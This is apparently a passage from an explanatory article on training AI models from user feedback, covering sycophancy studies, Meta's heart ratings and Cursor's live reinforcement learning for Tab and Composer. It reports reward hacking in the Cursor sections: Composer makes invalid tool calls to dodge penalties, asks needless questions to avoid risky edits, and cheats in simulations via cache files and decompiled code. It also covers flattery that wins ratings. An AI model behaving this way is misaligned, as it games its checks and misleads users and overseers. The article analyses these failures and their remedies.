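The Meta results don't show whether the extra hearts came from better answers or from more pleasant ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to flattering advice. In three experiments, 2,405 Americans either read a reply to a written dilemma or discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned a reply or chatbot that either took their side or criticised them.

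In the live chats, which had 800 participants, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the experiments with written dilemmas, 50% of people who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, against 75% of those who had not.

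There was no neutral chatbot for comparison. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said they had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have done nothing wrong and so had good reason to dislike that answer. This objection is weaker for the written dilemmas, because participants still preferred the reply that took the person's side even though an online community had already judged that person to be in the wrong.

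A rating also comes too early to show whether advice helped. The would-be café owner clicks thumbs-up minutes after reading that the idea is brilliant, but finds out a year later whether it was. Telling people to rate honestly wouldn't solve the problem, because participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair" and already believed they had received good advice.

### Who rates and who doesn't

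Han and colleagues found that heart reactions cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. People who want a train time or a tax rule tend to read the answer and leave without reacting.

Suppose that 95% of a company's answers are practical and one in 2,000 of these gets a heart, while the other 5% are companionable and one in 100 of these gets a heart. Out of a million answers, the 950,000 practical ones get 475 hearts and the 50,000 companionable ones get 500. The overall rate is close to Meta's, but 5% of the answers get more than half of the hearts. A model trained to get more hearts will learn mostly from people who want company, then use the same tone with people asking about tax rules.

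A missing rating is also ambiguous. Meta trained its reward model to treat every answer without a heart as a negative example, whether the user had found it useless or had got what they needed. Users who gave up on the chatbot because of a bad answer may never rate anything again.

Heavy users have many more chances to rate answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, but a company that counts every rating equally gives these users the most influence over its model. It could reduce this bias by counting each person once, however many answers they rate, and by surveying a random sample of users.

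### The case for keeping ratings

A company that ignored user ratings would miss other problems. Developers also train models on the judgements of paid raters, who follow the company's guidelines and may not want what users want. Users try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In April 2025, offline tests missed the model's flattery, but users complained about it immediately.

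User complaints can also be used to test models. For its August 2026 update, OpenAI collected anonymised conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and ran the new models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the previous default model. The complaints only determined which conversations were used, and a separate grader with web access checked the facts, so flattering users would not improve a model's score. This method works well for facts, but it would be harder to use for advice about a marriage, where no grader can look up the right answer.

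### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is for a company to contact a sample of users after a month and ask whether the advice helped. This would give bad consequences time to appear, but few people would reply, and a café can fail despite good advice. Measuring whether people return is easier but doesn't solve the problem, because the flattering chatbots in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also made people more inclined to return, and HH did well on daily use. Williams and colleagues warn that training for long-term results could make manipulation more effective as the methods improve.

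Another option is to keep ratings out of training and use them only for monitoring. Meta's reward model worked well for this. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts, the model's predictions closely matched the actual changes in hearts (a correlation of 0.95). A company could use such a model to spot a release that people will dislike. But if it makes many versions and always releases the one with the best ratings, it is still selecting for flattery, only more slowly. OpenAI chose HH partly in this way. It is safer to use ratings to decide when engineers should read the conversations than to decide which version to release.

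A company that does train on ratings can limit the weight it gives them. In Meta's test, the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less than the higher one and produced no visible loops of goodbyes. But no single limit is safe for every question. In the café example, the flattering answer won only when ratings had a weight above 0.5. If the honest answer's lead in quality had been 0.02 instead of 0.2, the flattering answer would have won at any weight above 0.05.

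A minimum standard for quality deals with the worst cases better. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. With a minimum quality of 0.7, the software would reject the flattering café answer, which scored 0.6, however much the user liked it. This depends on a grader that recognises flattery. If the grader missed it and gave the same answer 0.75, the answer would pass and would beat the honest one at any approval weight above 0.125. The company would therefore still need people to read some of the winning answers, and a rule that lets them stop a release even when the figures look good.

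## Cursor: training a coding assistant on what users do

Most people never rate an answer, but a code editor can record whether they keep the code it suggests. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, has trained two models on this implicit feedback. Tab suggests a developer's next change as they type, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in November.

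### When a suggestion is worth showing

Each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts what they will do next. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the developer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

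Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the developer wants. In 2022 an outside programmer found that GitHub's rival tool Copilot used a separate filter to determine when to show suggestions. The filter computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make no suggestion when one was likely to be wrong.

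In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the developer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The expected reward of showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. If the reward were 0.5 for acceptance and -0.5 for rejection, this threshold would be 50%.

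The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for possible jumps to other places in the code. If size didn't count, a closing bracket would earn as much as ten useful lines, and the model could score well by suggesting only the obvious.

Cursor trains Tab with a reinforcement learning method called policy gradient. The model makes its choices partly at random, and the direction in which to adjust its internal numbers afterwards is:

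average of [*R* × ∇ log π(*a*)]

Here *R* is the reward, π(*a*) is the probability that the model gave to its choice *a*, and ∇ marks the adjustment that would raise that probability fastest. Training makes a choice more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if its reward is negative. Suppose the model shows a suggestion at 500 of 1,000 similar places in developers' code, and the developers accept 50 and reject 450. The accepted suggestions add 37.5 to the total reward, the rejected ones subtract 112.5, and the 500 places without a suggestion add nothing, so training makes the model more likely to show nothing at such places.

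The calculation is correct only for the version of the model that made those suggestions. An updated model makes different ones, so Cursor has to release it and collect new reactions before the next step. Releasing a version and gathering the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor doesn't give the acceptance rates. If developers had accepted 30% of suggestions before, the change would look like this.

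| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had far fewer to reject. These figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions were as long or as useful as before.

### A new version of Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer closely, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to imitate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real user sessions.

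1. The editor records how developers respond to the current version, usually within an hour of an edit.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these sessions and turn the responses into rewards.
3. Training software calculates how to adjust the model and updates it.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the version to users who let the editor choose a model for them.

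The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, this speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Older data would increase the risk of training past the point where higher rewards mean better work. Cursor says that the rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and that it needs large batches of sessions to make progress.

The tests before each release are reliable only to the extent that their material is kept out of the training data. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of the company's code had accidentally been included in that model's training data, which gave it an advantage on CursorBench. The company didn't know how large the advantage was.

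Long sessions also make it hard to tell which step went wrong, because one reward covers hundreds of steps. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a partial remedy. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the reminder.

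### What the A/B test leaves open

Cursor used an A/B test to compare versions of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The company published no sample size, duration or margin of error, and it doesn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of requests previously led to a dissatisfied message and the change is relative, the new rate is about 9.7%, or 31 fewer such messages per 10,000 requests. A difference of that size equals two standard errors with about 72,000 requests in each group, and a popular editor can easily collect that many.

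Interpreting the figures is a bigger problem than ruling out chance. Cursor doesn't explain how long an edit must stay in the code to count as kept, or how its software detects dissatisfied messages. Faster answers may account for some of the fall in complaints, since people forgive a mistake more easily after waiting ten seconds than after waiting a minute. And if the training rewarded kept edits and penalised complaints, the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get more of one and fewer of the other. OpenAI's test of an update trained on thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness.

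### Two ways around a bad reward

Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

An example with invented rewards shows how this can happen. A successful edit earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a hard task with a 30% chance of success, an attempt earns −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0 because the example never reaches the training software. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so they become a growing share of what the model does.

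Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If each broken call scores −1, an attempt that scores −0.4 is the better choice again. The company hasn't explained how it discovered the problem.

Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Developers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking another question never became worse than making an edit. Without a change to the reward, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and stabilised the editing rate by altering the reward function. It hasn't published the new formula.

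One possible fix is to penalize questions. With the invented rewards above, an edit with success probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Without a penalty, the model does best by asking whenever *p* is below 50%. A penalty of 0.4 per question lowers that threshold to 30%.

Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended there because a developer who is typing hasn't asked for help. But when a developer gives Composer a task, an unnecessary question wastes their time.

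A model can also improve its A/B test figures by avoiding hard edits. Suppose developers keep 95% of 80 easy edits and 50% of 20 hard ones, or 86 out of 100. If the model asks questions instead of making ten of the hard edits, they keep 81 out of 90. The share kept rises from 86% to 90%, although the model is no better and makes fewer edits. For readers to detect this, Cursor would need to publish the number of edits per request alongside the share that developers keep.

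### Failures that users notice and failures they don't

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's action and the reward may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because in a simulation it raises the score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving".

One clear advantage of live training is that what a model learns from real sessions can't depend on their being simulated. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and try out tricks in the simulation.

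Cursor's own examples support the rest of the argument less well. Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching the unnecessary questions. Its monitoring tools, which use AI agents, also caught Composer 2.5 cheating in simulations. In some training tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. Once, it recovered the description of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Another time, it took apart compiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

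Users are good at catching failures they can see. If a button doesn't work, the developer will probably undo the edit or complain within minutes, and the model gets a bad reward. But a security hole can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a developer asks for a box where staff can search for customers. An insecure version puts whatever someone types straight into a database command. It works in the developer's tests, but an attacker can type a command that copies the whole customer list.

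The table compares two ways of writing such code, again with invented numbers. Developers notice 90% of visible failures and 2% of security holes. Code they keep scores 1 and code they reject scores −1.

| | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fails visibly | 10% | 5% |
| Has a security hole | 0% | 50% |
| Developers reject it | 9% | About 5.5% |
| Average reward | 0.82 | About 0.89 |

The insecure code gets a higher reward because it works slightly more often when the developer tries it. Training on these rewards would make security holes more common, even as developers kept a larger share of edits and complained less. Cursor argues that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. These developers want secure code, but their behaviour in the first hour doesn't show that.

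Cursor may have other checks against rewarding insecure code, but it seems to have published no figures on how often developers keep such code. It could run a security scanner on a random sample of kept edits and lower the reward for those with vulnerabilities. It could also check months later which edits someone had to repair. That information would arrive far too late for a five-hour training cycle, but it could show whether the quick rewards had favoured faulty code.

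The company expects agents to work for hours before a user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. This should help with visible failures, but it could make hidden ones harder to notice, since a developer who gets 3,000 new lines at once is less likely to read them all.

### Learning from follow-up messages

An ordinary chatbot has no edits to count, so researchers have tried to learn from users' follow-up messages, but these are hard to interpret. "Make it shorter" may be a complaint about a rambling answer, or the next step for someone who wanted a full draft first.

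Liu and colleagues tested whether the feedback they had found in long chats could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then used the rewrites for training. Using the content of the complaint, and not just the fact that the user was unhappy, helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. The feedback's value also depended heavily on how good the user's first request was. If someone asks a vague question and then complains about the answer, the complaint may mostly correct the question.

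Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's comment clearly helped a model fix the answer the comment was about. The two results are compatible. The comment "I meant the Paris in Texas" is enough to fix one answer about hotels, but a model trained on it might learn to bring up Texas when other people ask about Paris.

Other researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions, and used webcams to estimate where they looked. A reward model that used only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. When the researchers used the improved predictions to train eight LLMs, the gain in answer quality nearly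 tripled.

At 64% accuracy, more than one prediction in three is wrong, and paid workers may read more carefully than people at home. Few users would want a chatbot to film their eyes. Mouse movements are easier to collect, but users are less likely to realise that this data is being recorded.

Whether a developer keeps a coding assistant's edit is better evidence than any of the feedback above, because keeping it has consequences for the developer. But Cursor also looks for messages from dissatisfied users, and software can miss many of these, as Liu and colleagues' detector did. If such a detector mostly detects blunt complaints, a model trained on its output will learn more from blunt users than from polite ones.

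### Whose code Cursor learns from

Cursor's Privacy Mode setting determines whether the company may train on a user's work. If it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train models on them, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as of June 2026. If it is on, Cursor doesn't train on the user's data, and the outside companies whose models it offers have generally agreed not to store or train on it. The exceptions are models that Cursor labels as lacking such an agreement or that an administrator has to approve. Conversations that trigger an abuse detector may also be stored for investigation.

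Users choose the setting when they create an account and can change it later. The choice is easy to get wrong. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, published by a company that sells privacy services, Martisiute (2026) admits accidentally allowing training. In a team, the team's setting applies to every member.

According to Cursor's security page, as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, more than half of users have Privacy Mode on. Each request to the company's servers includes the user's privacy setting. Cursor's models may therefore learn from fewer than half of its users, and those users are unlikely to be typical. Banks and security companies have strong reasons to opt out, so the developers best able to spot insecure code may be underrepresented in the data used to compute rewards.

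Opting out also can't undo earlier training. Each new version of Composer starts from the previous one, so whatever the model learned from a developer's sessions in March may persist after the developer turns Privacy Mode on in April.

Storing users' sessions creates a security risk. In November 2026 Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* disclosed that an attacker had copied records of coding sessions kept for training. The attacker used an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, which ran training and models for Cursor and had exposed the key. All the records came from sessions with Privacy Mode off, and the theft affected fewer than 0.05% of the users who had it off. A few records contained passwords or keys for other services, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools.

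Most of the copied records dated from 2025. The five-hour cycle can't use sessions that old, because they come from models Cursor replaced long ago. Cursor kept the records for what it calls historical offline analysis. Deleting most records once a cycle had used them would have left the attacker much less to copy, but Cursor would also have lost material for training new models and investigating old faults.

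### Finding the version behind a fault

At one release every five hours, Cursor could publish 33 versions of Composer in a week, all under the same name. Suppose a developer discovers on Friday that Composer removed a safety check from a payment program on Monday. An engineer can't identify the version responsible from a log that records the model only as "Composer 1.5". The time of the change narrows the possibilities but may not identify the version, because two versions run side by side during an A/B test and a long session can continue across a release.

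Every log entry therefore needs the exact version number. Cursor's records should link that number to the sessions used in training, the reward function and the test results. Engineers could then plot the share of responses that include edits for each version and see when the unnecessary questions began. They could also find every other customer who used Monday's faulty version. Customers may not be able to record the exact version number in their own logs, since it is unclear whether Cursor shows it to users.

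To repeat Monday's request, the company would also have to keep Monday's model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a week of versions would take up about 33 terabytes. A large AI company can afford that, at least for a few months.

Approval is harder to arrange. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose records who approved each release and why. Someone who had to approve a release every five hours would soon stop reading the test results. It would make more sense for a named person to approve the tests and minimum scores, and for software to record how each version did against them. A person would then have to approve only the releases with unusual results, such as a sudden drop in edits.

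### After the purchase by SpaceX

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026, but the clearest change in the use of Cursor's data came in July, when Cursor released Grok 4.5. Cursor and SpaceX's AI business trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Cursor described it as its first model built for more than software engineering. Developers who had allowed training on their data to get a better coding assistant were now also helping to build a general model for finance and legal work.

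It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. SpaceX and Cursor have announced no change to it, but Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describe long training on difficult tasks and don't mention live feedback. Composer may still use live feedback, since Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size.

The new name seems to have changed little for users. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the editor, agent sessions and other companies' models work as before.

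SpaceX's AI business already had a coding tool called Grok Build. In July, a security researcher found that it was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Grok Build now runs on Cursor's harness.

Privacy Mode apparently still applies when people use Grok Bot, the personal assistant from SpaceX's AI business, through a Cursor account. A reply to yu-iskw in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, a thread on Cursor's forum, states that the setting also prevents that business from training on Grok Bot data. Cursor has been less clear about data use in other products. In August, it switched on a code-hosting service called Origin by default for paying customers without publishing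 data terms for it (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*).

The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, in the weeks before its August release. The outcome of their investigation is unclear. A log of the privacy setting and destination of every piece of training data would let the company quickly check whether confidential data had reached SpaceX.

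Cursor's sessions also contain text written by other companies' models. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the editor, citing earlier contract disputes with Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December under an agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). If those protections rule out training on OpenAI's answers, Grok Build will have to filter sessions by the model that wrote the code as well as by the user's privacy setting.
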